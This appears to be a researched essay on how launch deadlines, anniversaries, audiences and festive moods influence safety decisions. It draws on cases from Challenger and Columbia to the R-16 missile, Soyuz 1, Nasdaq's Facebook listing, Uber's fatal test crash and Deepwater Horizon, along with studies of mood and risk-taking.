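The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and that NASA and Thiokol had put schedules and costs above flight safety. The committee admitted that Congress had helped create the pressure.

Vaughan at first held a similar view and expected to write about misconduct. After reading the original documents in the National Archives, she concluded that the launch was a mistake made by people who were mostly following the rules. Her explanation has three parts.

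The first is normalization of deviance. The joint's designers had expected no O-ring damage. When damage first appeared, engineers analysed it, decided that the second ring would back up the first, and called the risk acceptable. That decision became the precedent for the next. Each time the damage got worse, it looked like a small step from what they had already accepted. By mid-1985 erosion was occurring on every flight, and the engineers took its regularity as a sign that they understood it. Thiokol's engineers, including the ones who later objected, had recommended all of those launches.

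The second part of Vaughan's explanation is what she calls a culture of production, in which people treat schedules and budgets as an ordinary part of the job, so nobody has to order them to hurry. Thiokol's engineers themselves set the teleconference for 8:15 pm so NASA could decide before fuelling began after midnight and avoid the cost of draining the tank. Because of this deadline, they never checked their charts together. In the charts, they recommended a limit of 53°F but also included test results suggesting that the rings would seal at 30°F, which made their argument easy to attack.

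The third is structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from seeing what others know, even when nobody is hiding anything. While Thiokol's managers talked with the line muted, people at the other two sites expected a cancellation, and Marshall's top decision-maker was listing whom to call. The engineers in Utah did not know they had this support. When the line reopened and nobody objected, the other sites could not tell that the engineers still opposed the launch.

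The testimony supports much of this. Boisjoly told the commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, within the range of earlier flights. Vaughan points out that NASA could have launched that afternoon, when the forecast was for 40 to 50°F. Managers who believed they were about to kill a crew would surely have waited a few hours. This is a strong argument against deliberate recklessness but a weaker one against schedule pressure, because people who want to launch may find it easier to believe that launching is safe. An afternoon launch would not have settled the dispute, because 50°F was also below Thiokol's limit.

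Vaughan's claim that NASA's managers followed every launch rule fits the record less well. After severe O-ring damage in April 1985, Mulloy's office placed a formal restriction on the flights that followed, then waived it six times in a row. According to the Rogers Commission, the office did not report the restriction to the programme's managers, although the rules required it to. The House Committee on Science and Technology added that Reinartz may have broken NASA policy by not telling headquarters about the teleconference, and that managers waived their own launch criteria on the morning of the launch without a valid technical reason.

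Vaughan also writes that the erosion of 1985 matched the engineers' predictions. However, the damage that led to the restriction was in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, and exceeded their predictions. They had predicted at most 0.070 inches of erosion on the first ring and 0.004 on the second, but found 0.171 and 0.032. Mulloy's office recognized this as a danger signal, since it imposed the restriction, but then let the flights continue.

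Boisjoly's testimony also differs from Vaughan's account on whether engineers supported the launch. Vaughan reports that some engineers favoured launching, that the commission never called them to testify, and that all but two thought Thiokol's analysis was flawed. Boisjoly swore that nobody in the room in Utah except the managers spoke in favour of launching, though he knew that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision. Both accounts could be true if those engineers kept quiet. Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear an engineer out and decide otherwise, but he objected that they had asked him to prove the wrong thing.

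The two sides agree on much of what happened. The House committee thought the fundamental problem was several years of poor technical decisions, rather than the failure to pass on Thiokol's warning, which is much the same history that Vaughan describes. Vaughan agrees that production pressure had a "tremendous impact", but says it affected everyone involved, including the engineers who objected. They differ mainly on whether managers knew what they were risking. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone at the teleconference supported the launch while believing the shuttle would probably be lost. The record does show that people with a schedule to keep demanded far stronger evidence for waiting than for flying.

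### Columbia and the date for Node 2

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and this time the investigators identified a specific date, February 19, 2004. NASA planned to launch Node 2 that day, a section that would complete the core of the American part of the International Space Station. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the date was realistic when planners chose it in 2001. The station was late and over budget, and NASA had to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. Technical problems then grounded the shuttles for part of 2002, but NASA did not move the date, which left ten flights to prepare and launch in under 16 months.

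NASA headquarters sent out a screen saver that counted down to February 19. Employees found it funny because they did not think NASA could make the date, but they also understood that the date mattered to headquarters. Typically, more than half the slides in the monthly briefings to NASA's chief covered how many spare days remained in the schedule. To save time, managers cut some tests, ran more tasks at once, scheduled work over the holidays and planned a third shift. By December 2002 they still expected to be one or two months late, but the target date stayed the same.

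By then NASA had also grown used to a fault in the shuttle's external fuel tank. Designers had specified that the tank must shed no debris that could endanger the shuttle, but pieces of its insulating foam came off on most flights. NASA replaced 300 heat-protection tiles damaged on Columbia's first flight, in 1981. Over the years, managers came to see foam strikes as damage to repair between flights. The investigation board, which brought in Vaughan, called this "normalization of deviance".

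In October 2002, on a mission called STS-112, a piece of foam about a foot long broke off the tank and gouged one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing it as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that someone had to fix the problem, or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle, before the next launch. NASA had given that label to every earlier known loss of foam from that part of the tank. This time managers assigned an "action" instead, which only required the tank's engineers to find the cause and propose a fix by a deadline. The deadline was already later than the next planned launch, and managers then moved it to after Columbia's flight as well. The change of label shifted the burden of proof, as an argument had done at Thiokol.

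At the readiness review for the next flight, the tank's managers argued that foam had never yet caused dangerous damage and that the chance of losing more was no higher than before. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the foam would stay in place. The board later found that foam had come off that spot on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%, including two losses that NASA had missed.

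On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off, foam from the same place hit its left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, and managers refused the request. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, looked up the earlier argument for flying with foam losses and emailed a colleague that it "was lousy then and still is". She had attended the meeting that accepted it. She was also helping to prepare the next shuttle launch, and the board found that most of her questions about the strike concerned that next launch. The wing damage caused Columbia to break apart on re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

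Senior NASA managers told the board that they had felt no undue pressure over Node 2. Employees in both the shuttle and station programmes said the opposite, and the board believed them. It wrote that the pressure "unquestionably affected Columbia", but in its formal findings it said only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions such as the one about STS-112.

The caution seems right. Managers had been excusing foam losses for years before anyone chose a date for Node 2, and they had another reason to launch quickly after STS-112, since a crew on the space station was approaching its 180-day limit. But STS-112 was the first time they had withheld the anomaly label from a known loss of this kind, at a time when an anomaly could have delayed a schedule with almost no slack. The evidence from Columbia's own flight is better, because emails and meeting records show managers asking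 how the foam strike would affect the next launch while the damaged shuttle was still in orbit.

The Node 2 date did not apply to Columbia's mission, which had nothing to do with the space station. NASA had repeatedly postponed the mission in favour of flights with higher priority. However, Columbia was due to start flying to the station later in 2003, and a delay to any station flight now threatened the Node 2 date. The board considered deadlines a useful management tool and did not ask NASA to give them up. It recommended matching the flight schedule to the available resources and regularly checking whether the extra risk of meeting each deadline was understood and acceptable.

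## Anniversaries, ceremonies and demonstrations before an audience

Nothing in the testimony shows that the audience influenced the managers who approved Challenger's launch, although a teacher was aboard and much of the country was watching. The audience's role seems clearer at other launches. Some organisers chose a date for its meaning, others held a ceremony around an unfinished product, and others were preparing to impress one important visitor.

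### What an audience adds to a deadline

A project that is one day late for an anniversary misses it completely, and the next one is a year away, whereas missing an ordinary target by a day loses only about a day. The calendar also fixes the anniversary's date, regardless of how long the work is expected to take.

A manager who weighs costs should postpone a launch when:

risk removed by waiting × loss from a failure > cost of waiting

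In an invented example, a failure costs 500 units and an ordinary day of delay costs 1. Waiting a day is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of failure by more than 0.2 percentage points (1 ÷ 500). If waiting means missing an anniversary, and that costs 30 units, the threshold rises to 6 points (30 ÷ 500). Once the anniversary has passed, it falls back to 0.2. So if symbolic dates affect decisions, we should expect managers to accept more faults just before such a date than just after it.

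An audience also makes a cancellation more visible. Guests who travel to a cancelled launch know about the cancellation, but nobody can see the accident it prevented. But an audience would also see a failure, which should make managers more careful. If an audience made cancellation and failure each ten times worse for managers, they would still cancel at the same level of risk. An audience should push managers towards launching mainly when they expect any failure to come later, or when they can hide it.

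Before a demonstration, people work on what the audience will see, and the engineers who prepare it have less time for everything else. A rehearsed demonstration shows that a product can work once, under conditions its makers chose.

### The R-16 missile, October 1960

The R-16 was a Soviet nuclear missile that blew up on its launch pad in Kazakhstan on October 24, 1960, half an hour before its first planned test flight. Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo*, a history of the Soviet space programme, puts the death toll at 126 and cites other counts from 92 to 165.

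Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, chaired the state commission that ran the test, and the missile's chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, was one of his deputies. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the two men hoped to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a successful flight as a present for November 7, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. The rocket designer Boris Chertok, cited in Smithsonian Magazine, wrote that the first launch had been planned for July 1961 until Nedelin decided to fly by the anniversary. If Chertok is right, Nedelin shortened the schedule by about eight months.

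The crew fuelled the missile on October 23. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong set of membranes, the seals that kept propellant out of the engine lines. After that, the missile could stay fuelled for two days at most. The crew had no procedure for draining it, and a drained missile could not have flown. The general in charge of the test range later said his team had proposed draining it anyway and taking it off the pad, but was refused. Instead, the commission ordered technicians to repair the missile with its tanks full.

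The next evening, Nedelin was supposed to watch from a terrace 800 metres away. When he heard of another delay, he drove to the pad and sat on a chair less than 20 metres from the missile. At least 200 people were nearby, although the rules required all non-essential people to leave before fuelling. To save time, technicians were running several tests at once and had already switched on the missile's batteries. Someone then noticed that a sequencing switch was in the wrong position and turned it back to zero. As it moved, the switch sent a start command to the second-stage engine, which burned through the fuel tank below.

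The anniversary is a good explanation for why the missile was on the pad in October, but a weaker one for the fatal decision to repair it while it was fuelled. November 7 was still two weeks away, and the burst membranes had created a much shorter deadline. Even so, scrapping the missile might have meant missing the anniversary. Siddiqi's account stresses military need instead. The Soviet Union's existing long-range missile was impractical as a weapon, and Khrushchev had just boasted at the United Nations that his country was turning out rockets "like sausages from a machine". The official inquiry blamed a design flaw in the control system and managers who were too confident in the missile and made decisions without thorough analysis.

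Witnesses recalled at least two calls from the Kremlin that day asking when the missile would fly, but it is not clear that Khrushchev made them. Some witnesses thought Nedelin went to the pad out of dedication, while others thought he was mostly in the way.

Nedelin was trying to please Khrushchev, who would have noticed a missed anniversary. The government could keep an explosion secret from everyone else, so the public was hardly an audience. Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and did not publish the real story until 1989.

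### Soyuz 1, April 1967

The cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died on April 24, 1967, when the parachutes of the new Soyuz spacecraft failed. In *Fifty years later*, published in The Space Review, Siddiqi reconstructs the mission from diaries, memoirs and recordings of Komarov's conversations with the ground.

All three earlier test flights, which were uncrewed, had gone wrong. One spacecraft was destroyed on its way back to Earth, one never left the ground because its rocket exploded and wrecked the launch pad, and recovery teams found the third at the bottom of a lake with a hole in its heat shield. In February and March 1967 the engineers debated whether to fly another uncrewed test, and most recommended going straight to a crewed flight. The plan was also ambitious. Komarov would launch alone, three more cosmonauts would follow a day later in Soyuz 2, and after the two craft docked, two of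 the three would climb across to join him.

On April 14 specialists told the state commission about at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft. The next day Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of training the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident of success but saw "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object to the launch". Thiokol's engineers faced the same reversed burden of proof 19 years later. The commission formally approved the launch on April 20, then re-enacted its choice of crews for television.

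After Komarov reached orbit, one of his spacecraft's two solar panels failed to open and its orientation sensors stopped working. The ground team cancelled Soyuz 2 and brought him back early. According to the official explanation, as reported in The Space Review, air pressure inside the cabin squeezed the main parachute's container during the descent, so the small parachute could not pull the main one out. The reserve parachute then tangled with the small one.

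One more uncrewed flight would probably have exposed the parachute fault. The earlier flights had not revealed it because only one of the three spacecraft landed intact, and a hole in its heat shield had let the pressure equalise. Siddiqi concludes that the crew of Soyuz 2 would almost certainly have died in the same way. But at least four drop tests had also not revealed the fault, and none of the three senior officials known to have objected to the launch had considered the parachutes.

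The flight was probably timed for May Day, one of the main Soviet holidays, but this is not proven. RussianSpaceWeb says only that political pressure for a spectacular flight is "widely believed". Komarov dedicated the mission to the Revolution's 50th anniversary, which was more than six months away. Vasilii Mishin, who ran the design bureau, complained in a 1990 interview about ignorant officials shouting at his staff to hurry, but denied that deadlines had caused any mistakes. He had recommended the flight, so he had an interest in denying this. Siddiqi lists the anniversaries as one of three underlying causes. Another is that the Soviet Union had gone two years without a crewed flight, while the United States had flown ten. The third, which he thinks was perhaps the most important, is a system that discouraged dissent.

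The holiday may have affected what the Soviet Union launched more than when. Siddiqi points out that another uncrewed test would not have been much of a May Day celebration. A tight deadline alone would favour the simplest mission that could be ready in time, but an audience made the most impressive mission more attractive. That mission put up to four lives at risk.

The best-known stories about Komarov's death are false or unsupported. In one, American listening stations recorded him crying with rage at the engineers as he fell, and in another, the Soviet premier wept while speaking to him by video. The transcripts show him calm and practical throughout. Nobody could have heard him during the final fall, because the antennas he needed were in the lines of the parachute that never opened. According to Smithsonian Magazine, no credible source has produced the supposed recording. Siddiqi also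 doubts the claim that Mishin refused to approve the launch.

### Boeing's 787, July 2007

Boeing unveiled its 787 airliner on July 8, 2007, a date almost certainly chosen because Americans write it as 7/8/07. ANA (2007), the Japanese airline that was its first customer, described 15,000 guests at the factory near Seattle, another 50,000 Boeing employees watching from elsewhere in the city, and a satellite broadcast in ten languages.

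The Boeing 787 shown at the July 8, 2007 ceremony was far from finished. AIN's *Boeing Publicly Reveals 787* (2007) reported that workers had assembled it with temporary fasteners because permanent ones were in short supply, and would have to replace them before it could fly. Six weeks later, AviationPros' *First 787 still missing parts* (2007) described the aircraft at the ceremony as a partly empty shell. Mechanics had since undone some of the work done for the ceremony, removing the engines, doors and tail fin so that they could install the systems left out earlier.

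Boeing's leaders knew at the ceremony that the 787 was full of temporary parts and lacked wiring it needed to fly, according to HeraldNet's *What Boeing did right — and wrong on the 787*. They still promised a first flight in about two months, but the aircraft did not fly until December 2009, more than two years after the ceremony.

The ceremony can account for only a small part of that delay. Fortune attributed most of it to a handful of suppliers that were too slow to increase production of parts ranging from fasteners to whole fuselage sections. Boeing had spread the work among dozens of partners around the world, and their late deliveries would have delayed the aircraft even without the ceremony.

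The ceremony did not lead to an unsafe flight either. Boeing showed an unfinished aircraft but did not fly it, and Travel Weekly's *Boeing rolls out 787 Dreamliner* (2007) reported that the 787 was not ready to fly. The case is good evidence that a ceremony can change the order in which people do their work, but it provides little evidence about safety decisions.

### Nasdaq and the Facebook listing, May 2012

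On May 18, 2012, managers at the Nasdaq exchange removed a failing check so that Facebook's shares could begin trading. The US market regulator, the SEC (2013), reconstructed the decision almost minute by minute.

Nasdaq opens trading in a new share with an auction called the cross. A program collects the buy and sell orders, finds the price at which the most shares would change hands, and passes the result to the system that matches buyers with sellers. This normally takes one or two milliseconds. A validation check then tests whether both systems hold the same orders. If someone cancelled an order during the calculation, the check fails and the program calculates again.

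Courthouse News quotes the SEC's explanation of the flaw, which was that each new calculation accounted for only the first cancellation to arrive during the previous one. If cancellations kept arriving faster than the program could recalculate, it would never catch up. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines NASDAQ for Violations Surrounding Facebook IPO* reports that Nasdaq had tested its systems with up to 40,000 orders before the listing but received more than 496,000 on the day.

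According to the Federal Register (2013), the cross should have finished at 11:05 am. When it stalled, senior managers held an emergency conference call. Engineers told them that the validation check was blocking the cross, but could not say exactly why. The engineers suggested switching to a duplicate matching system and deleting the code that ran the check. The managers agreed, and trading opened at 11:30. The managers knew that some cancelled orders would go through by mistake, and planned for Nasdaq to take the other side of those trades, although its rules did not allow this.

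Nasdaq officials did not know that the program was 19 minutes behind and still using the orders it had at 11:11. The opening auction therefore left out more than 38,000 orders, about 30,000 of which were stuck for over two hours. The program that confirmed trades to brokers also stopped working, because it depended on a check that had been deleted, so brokers could not tell how many shares they owned. Officials had noticed just before the opening that the totals did not match. They later discussed halting trading but decided against it because they expected to fix everything within minutes, and they did not reconsider even when a large broker asked them to stop. Nasdaq paid a $10 million penalty, then the largest ever against an exchange, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

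This is the clearest override of the five cases, because the managers removed a failing check and went ahead without knowing why it had failed. Whether they did so because of the audience is much less clear. In its order, quoted by NYU Law, the SEC wrote that "the eyes of the investing world" were on the listing, and an SEC official criticised Nasdaq's "hasty decision-making". But hundreds of thousands of orders were waiting, and the delay was costly for investors whether or not anyone was watching. Nasdaq's chief executive, Robert Greifeld, blamed "poor design" in the software, according to Treasury & Risk (2012).

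Publicity did contribute more directly, by attracting the orders that set off the fault. HealthCare.gov had the same problem with its many visitors a year later. A well-publicised launch puts the heaviest load on a system when its operators have the least experience of running it.

### Uber's self-driving cars, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Press reports soon revealed that Uber's staff had been preparing a demonstration ride for their chief executive. The official investigation and the press reports support different claims, so the crash can't simply be attributed to those preparations.

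The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road.

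The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to give the software time to check whether the danger was real or the operator time to take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, hitting the woman at 39 mph.

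Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second wait because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radar signals. In a later test that recreated the crash, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Each car had carried two people until the autumn of 2017, when Uber gave both jobs to one person. Uber said that a new tablet had made the work simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Managers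 could check on operators through a camera inside each car, but rarely did unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use in less than a year.

The New York Times reported on the demonstration, drawing on company documents and people who were not allowed to speak publicly. Autofile, which carried the report, says that Uber's managers in Arizona wanted to give the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a "glitch-free ride" in April. They were struggling to reach a target of about 13 miles between human interventions. According to an extract in Boing Boing (2018), Khosrowshahi had considered closing the self-driving programme when he took over the company, and the Arizona team saw his visit as a critical chance to show progress. Fortune (2018) adds that Uber planned to open a driverless taxi service in Arizona by December. Khosrowshahi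 cancelled the visit, which the company said had nothing to do with the crash.

The team had a motive to suppress braking, because a car that braked for imaginary obstacles would have spoiled the ride. But Uber would have needed to deal with false alarms even without a visit, since sudden braking is unpleasant for any passenger and dangerous for the car behind. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention a demonstration. Linking the wait before braking to the visit would require dated engineering records showing that Uber added or lengthened the wait because of the visit.

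The demonstration is an even less likely reason for the switch to one operator, because Uber made the switch about six months before the planned ride. Matousek wrote in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* that some employees worried about the change. Its stated purpose was to put more cars on the road, which would have helped Uber gather test data before the December launch but done little for a single ride in April.

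## What a festive mood does to judgements of risk

A launch party might change a safety decision by putting people in a good mood, but no published study appears to have tested this by comparing go/no-go decisions made before a party with similar decisions made without one. The evidence comes from laboratory gambles, lottery sales, hospital records and a visit to an oil rig, none of which closely resembles a launch.

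### Why a good mood could push either way

According to one theory, people use their feelings to judge how dangerous the world is. Cheerful people also recall happy events more easily than unhappy ones, so accidents seem less likely to them. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to read a short newspaper-style report and then estimate how often various misfortunes happen. People who had read about a tragic death gave higher estimates for all sorts of risks, including ones unrelated to that death. A happy story lowered the estimates by a comparable amount.

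The rival theory, whose main proponent was the psychologist Alice Isen, is that happy people avoid serious losses because they want to stay happy. *Influence of Positive Affect on the Subjective Utility of Gains and Losses* (Isen, Nygren and Ashby, 1988) describes Isen's 1983 experiment with Robert Patrick, in which people played roulette with points that stood for their course credit. People who had just received a small gift bet more than those who had received nothing when the chance of winning was 83%, but significantly less when it was 17%. In a 1987 experiment, happy players demanded better odds than other players before they would bet all ten of their chips.

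Isen and colleagues then tried to measure how much people minded losing. They gave 110 students 20 chips each and had them choose between pairs of gambles. The students knew they could lose their course credit or earn an extra one. In one series, they chose between losing 10 points for certain and taking a gamble with an even chance of winning 10 or losing a larger amount. Someone who cares only about the average result should be indifferent when the larger amount is 30, because (10 − 30) ÷ 2 = −10. Someone who especially dislikes big losses will accept the gamble only if the amount is smaller than that. Students in the happy group disliked losses more than the others did, while the two groups differed less in how they valued gains.

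Both theories could be right. In a 1985 experiment by Thomas Nygren and Isen, happy people thought they were more likely to win and still avoided bets that they might lose. The weight that someone gives to a possible failure depends on two things:

weight of a failure = how likely it seems × how bad it would feel

Suppose a good mood makes a failure seem half as likely but 50% worse. The failure then carries 75% of its former weight in the person's decision (0.5 × 1.5), and the person takes more risks. If the failure seems still half as likely but three times as bad, its weight rises to 150% (0.5 × 3), and the person takes fewer risks.

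It is also unclear which loss a happy launch team would try to avoid. Isen's players could turn down a bet and keep both their credit and their good mood. But cancelling a launch on the day of the party would certainly spoil the team's mood, while going ahead would spoil it only if something went wrong. A team that wants to stay happy might therefore launch, or put off dealing with a worrying test report until the next morning. The players were also risking their own credit, while a faulty product may mostly hurt strangers.

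### How large the laboratory effects are

Many of these experiments were too small to measure a modest effect. Isen and colleagues had 53 people in the happy group and 57 in the other. With groups of that size, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about half a standard deviation. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small, they would need about 390 people per group. Small studies that detect a small effect tend to exaggerate it, because only an overestimate is big enough to reach statistical significance.

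Matteo Marini's *Emotions and financial risk‐taking in the lab* (2023) is a meta-analysis that pools 114 estimates from 26 articles on how happiness, sadness, fear and anger affect gambling with money. On average, making people happy had a fairly small effect on the risks they took.

Another meta-analysis, *The influence of incidental emotions on decision making under risk*, covers 28 experiments on emotions unrelated to the decision being made. It tests a third theory, in which an emotion's pleasantness matters less than how certain and in control it makes people feel. For example, anger and fear are both unpleasant, but angry people tend to feel surer of themselves, so the theory predicts that they will take more risks. The results only partly fitted this theory. They did not depend on whether the choices had financial consequences, which counts somewhat against Isen's view that happy people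 become cautious mainly when they could lose something real. They also did not depend on whether other participants were present, though experiments with strangers in a laboratory are weak evidence about colleagues at a party.

Other studies have found that good moods have little or no effect on risk-taking. In one experiment, film clips made people feel calm, happy, anxious or sad, as intended, but had no detectable effect on how much risk they took, even compared with people who had seen no clips. A meta-analysis of 91 experiments on risky habits such as smoking and drinking found that bad moods reliably made people behave more riskily, and stress had a stronger effect, but good moods generally had none. If the same pattern holds for safety decisions, stress in a launch team is more worrying than cheerfulness.

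### Lottery sales after unexpected good news

A city's lottery sales can reveal effects too small to detect in a laboratory. In *Unexpected but Incidental Positive Outcomes Predict Real-World Gambling*, Otto, Fleming and Glimcher (2016) studied New York City, where people spend about $1.3 billion a year on fixed-odds lottery games. They compared daily sales with the results of local sports teams and the amount of sunshine. They looked for patterns in the 2011 data, then tested their hypothesis on the 2012 data, which reduces the risk of mistaking a chance pattern for a real effect.

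They were interested in surprises, so they kept a running estimate of each team's chance of winning and updated it after every game:

surprise = result − expected chance of winning

new expectation = old expectation + 0.1 × surprise

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If a team with a 40% chance wins, the surprise is 0.6 and the expectation rises to 46%. If a team with a 90% chance wins, the surprise is 0.1.

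New Yorkers bought more lottery tickets on the day after their teams did better than expected, and on sunny days after a cloudy spell. Expected wins and sunshine in itself had no clear effect, and surprises involving other cities' teams did not produce the same effect. Even large surprises changed daily sales by at most 0.5%, or about $18,000 on an average day. Otto and colleagues also report an increase of $160,000 on days when several teams win unexpectedly, but that would be more than 4% of average sales, which is inconsistent with the 0.5% maximum.

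This suggests that a planned launch party, which employees have usually known about for weeks, should matter less than unexpected good news, such as passing a difficult test at the first attempt. But lottery tickets are cheap, and Isen's theory is also consistent with happy people taking small risks more freely, so we can't infer from the sales figures what people do when a serious loss is possible.

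Mood may not be the cause. Otto and colleagues point out that a pleasant surprise releases dopamine, a brain chemical that affects risk-taking, and that this could happen without changing people's mood. People who have just seen one unlikely event might also conclude that another could happen.

### Operations on the surgeon's birthday

The closest evidence from professionals whose mistakes can kill comes from surgery. In *Patient mortality after surgery on the surgeon’s birthday*, Kato, Jena and Tsugawa (2020) studied 980,876 emergency operations that 47,489 American surgeons performed between 2011 and 2014. The operations were on Medicare patients aged 65 to 99 who had one of 17 common procedures within three days of entering hospital. Surgeons' birthdays are useful to researchers because patients are unlikely to know them and the hospital's staffing stays the same.

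| | Surgeon's birthday | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2,064 | 978,812 |
| Deaths within 30 days | 145 | 54,824 |
| Death rate before adjustment | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Death rate after adjustment | 6.9% | 5.6% |

The adjusted figures account for the patients' age, illnesses and other characteristics, and compare each surgeon's birthday with the same surgeon's other days. The difference of 1.3 percentage points is a 23% increase in the death rate, or about 27 extra deaths among the 2,064 birthday patients. But the estimate is very uncertain because there were so few birthday operations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 2.5 points, or about 2 to 52 extra deaths.

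Kato and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the result. They gave every surgeon a random false birthday, repeated the analysis 1,000 times, and found that the effect of the real birthdays was larger than the effect in 99.5% of those repetitions. They also found no increase on the date six months from each surgeon's birthday.

The study attracted a lot of criticism. In *Are surgeons just a little bit less careful when operating*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the retired public health worker Peter Sainsbury summarised five hostile replies from the journal's website. The critics attacked the design and the statistics, pointed out that the researchers had no surgical experience, and feared that patients would lose trust in their surgeons. Sainsbury thought the critics were a little precious but accepted that the finding might be wrong. In *Christmas, Death and Surgeons' Birthdays*,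 Neuroskeptic (2020) objected mainly to the journal publishing research on patients' deaths in its light-hearted Christmas issue, near an article on whether monkeys can read x-rays.

The most detailed critique is *Are Surgeons More Likely To Kill You On Their Birthday?* by Chuck Dinerstein (2020), a vascular surgeon who works for the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. He suspected that the result was due to chance, because the difference was not statistically significant for any of the 17 procedures on its own. This objection is weak because dividing 2,064 operations among 17 procedures leaves about 120 each, with around seven expected deaths, so a 23% increase would add only one or two. The death rate was higher on birthdays for all but two of the procedures that Kato and colleagues could analyse separately.

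Dinerstein's stronger objection was that complications were no more common on surgeons' birthdays, and planned operations were no more deadly. If surgeons were operating worse, one would expect more complications. Kato and colleagues had already noted that their measure of complications was narrow, covering such things as bleeding and objects left inside the patient.

Another problem is that surgeons can choose whether to work on their birthdays. On that day 1,805 operated, compared with 2,144 the day before and 2,027 the day after. If some postponed their milder cases, the remaining patients would have been sicker than average, and more of them would have died even with equally good surgery. The birthday patients looked no sicker in the insurance records, with a predicted death rate of 5.5% against 5.6% on other days, but those records leave out much of what a surgeon sees. The tests with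 false birthdays cannot rule out this explanation, because surgeons rearrange their work only around real ones.

If the effect is real, hurry and distraction explain it better than mood. Kato and colleagues suggest that surgeons may rush to get to dinner, chat with colleagues about the birthday, receive more phone messages, leave more of the work to trainees, or be slower to return to the hospital when a patient gets worse. All of these could happen without a good mood making surgeons underestimate the danger. Deaths were also more common when surgeons had a busy operating list on their birthday, which fits with hurrying, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

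The effect was not larger on Fridays, when parties are more likely, or on fortieth, fiftieth and sixtieth birthdays, which suggests that celebration was not the main cause. However, each of these groups contained so few operations that the researchers could have missed a difference. They had no record of how long operations took or what caused the deaths, and UCLA, where two of them worked, acknowledged that they could not identify the mechanism.

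Evidence from public holidays is even harder to interpret. Kato and colleagues cite a 27% increase in deaths among emergency patients admitted on Scottish public holidays, but holidays also change which patients come to hospital and how many staff are there to treat them. Drug approvals issued just before holidays are similarly hard to interpret because the festive season coincides with a deadline.

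### The executives' visit to Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, four executives from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. BP was paying for the well, and Transocean owned the rig. The executives had come partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. That night the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 workers.

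The crew had spent part of the day on a negative pressure test, which checks whether the cement at the bottom of a well is keeping oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched to see whether it rose again. It rose in the drill pipe, a sign that the cement was leaking, but a second line connected to the well showed no pressure. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the difference and decided the well had passed.

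Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, analysed the visit in 2011. All four executives had drilling experience. During their tour, they entered the drilling cabin while the crew were discussing the confusing results. The tour moved on to let the crew work undisturbed, and one executive suggested that two senior rig staff stay behind to help. The same executive later asked the rig's manager whether the test had gone well and got a thumbs-up.

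Hopkins argues that the visitors could have prevented the disaster by asking what the readings were and why the crew trusted them. Instead, they focused on hazards such as slips and falls. The crew's safety record measured injuries from these hazards, so it gave the visitors little information about the risk of a blowout.

Hopkins's explanation therefore concerns what the executives paid attention to, and it would apply equally to a routine inspection with nothing to celebrate. It also benefits from hindsight, since leaving a busy crew alone would have seemed polite on any other day. The people who misread the test were working in the drilling cabin, not attending a celebration, and the well was already weeks behind schedule. The visit may have done some harm by distracting senior staff who would otherwise have been watching the well, but Kato and colleagues suspect the same kind of distraction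 in the operating room.

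## Why people stay silent before a launch, and what they learn from success

Sometimes a launch goes ahead because the person who knows about a fault doesn't mention it. Researchers call the general reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. Before a launch, speaking up has immediate and fairly certain drawbacks: the launch may be delayed, colleagues see their work held back, and someone takes the blame. The harm from keeping quiet may never happen, and if it does, it may fall mostly on strangers.

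In an invented example, a tester finds a fault with a 2% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm to users. Fixing it would delay the launch, at a cost of 10 units. The delay is worthwhile, because the expected harm is 20 units (2% × 1,000). But a tester who thinks only of the personal consequences will speak up only when:

chance of harm × blame for having kept quiet > cost of speaking up

Suppose taking the blame after a disaster would be 20 times as bad for the tester as annoying everyone. With a 2% chance of harm, staying silent is on average only 0.4 times as bad as annoying everyone (2% × 20), so the tester keeps quiet. Speaking up would be better for the tester only if the chance of harm exceeded 5%. If several people know about the fault, each can also hope that someone else will mention it.

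### Experiments on failing software projects

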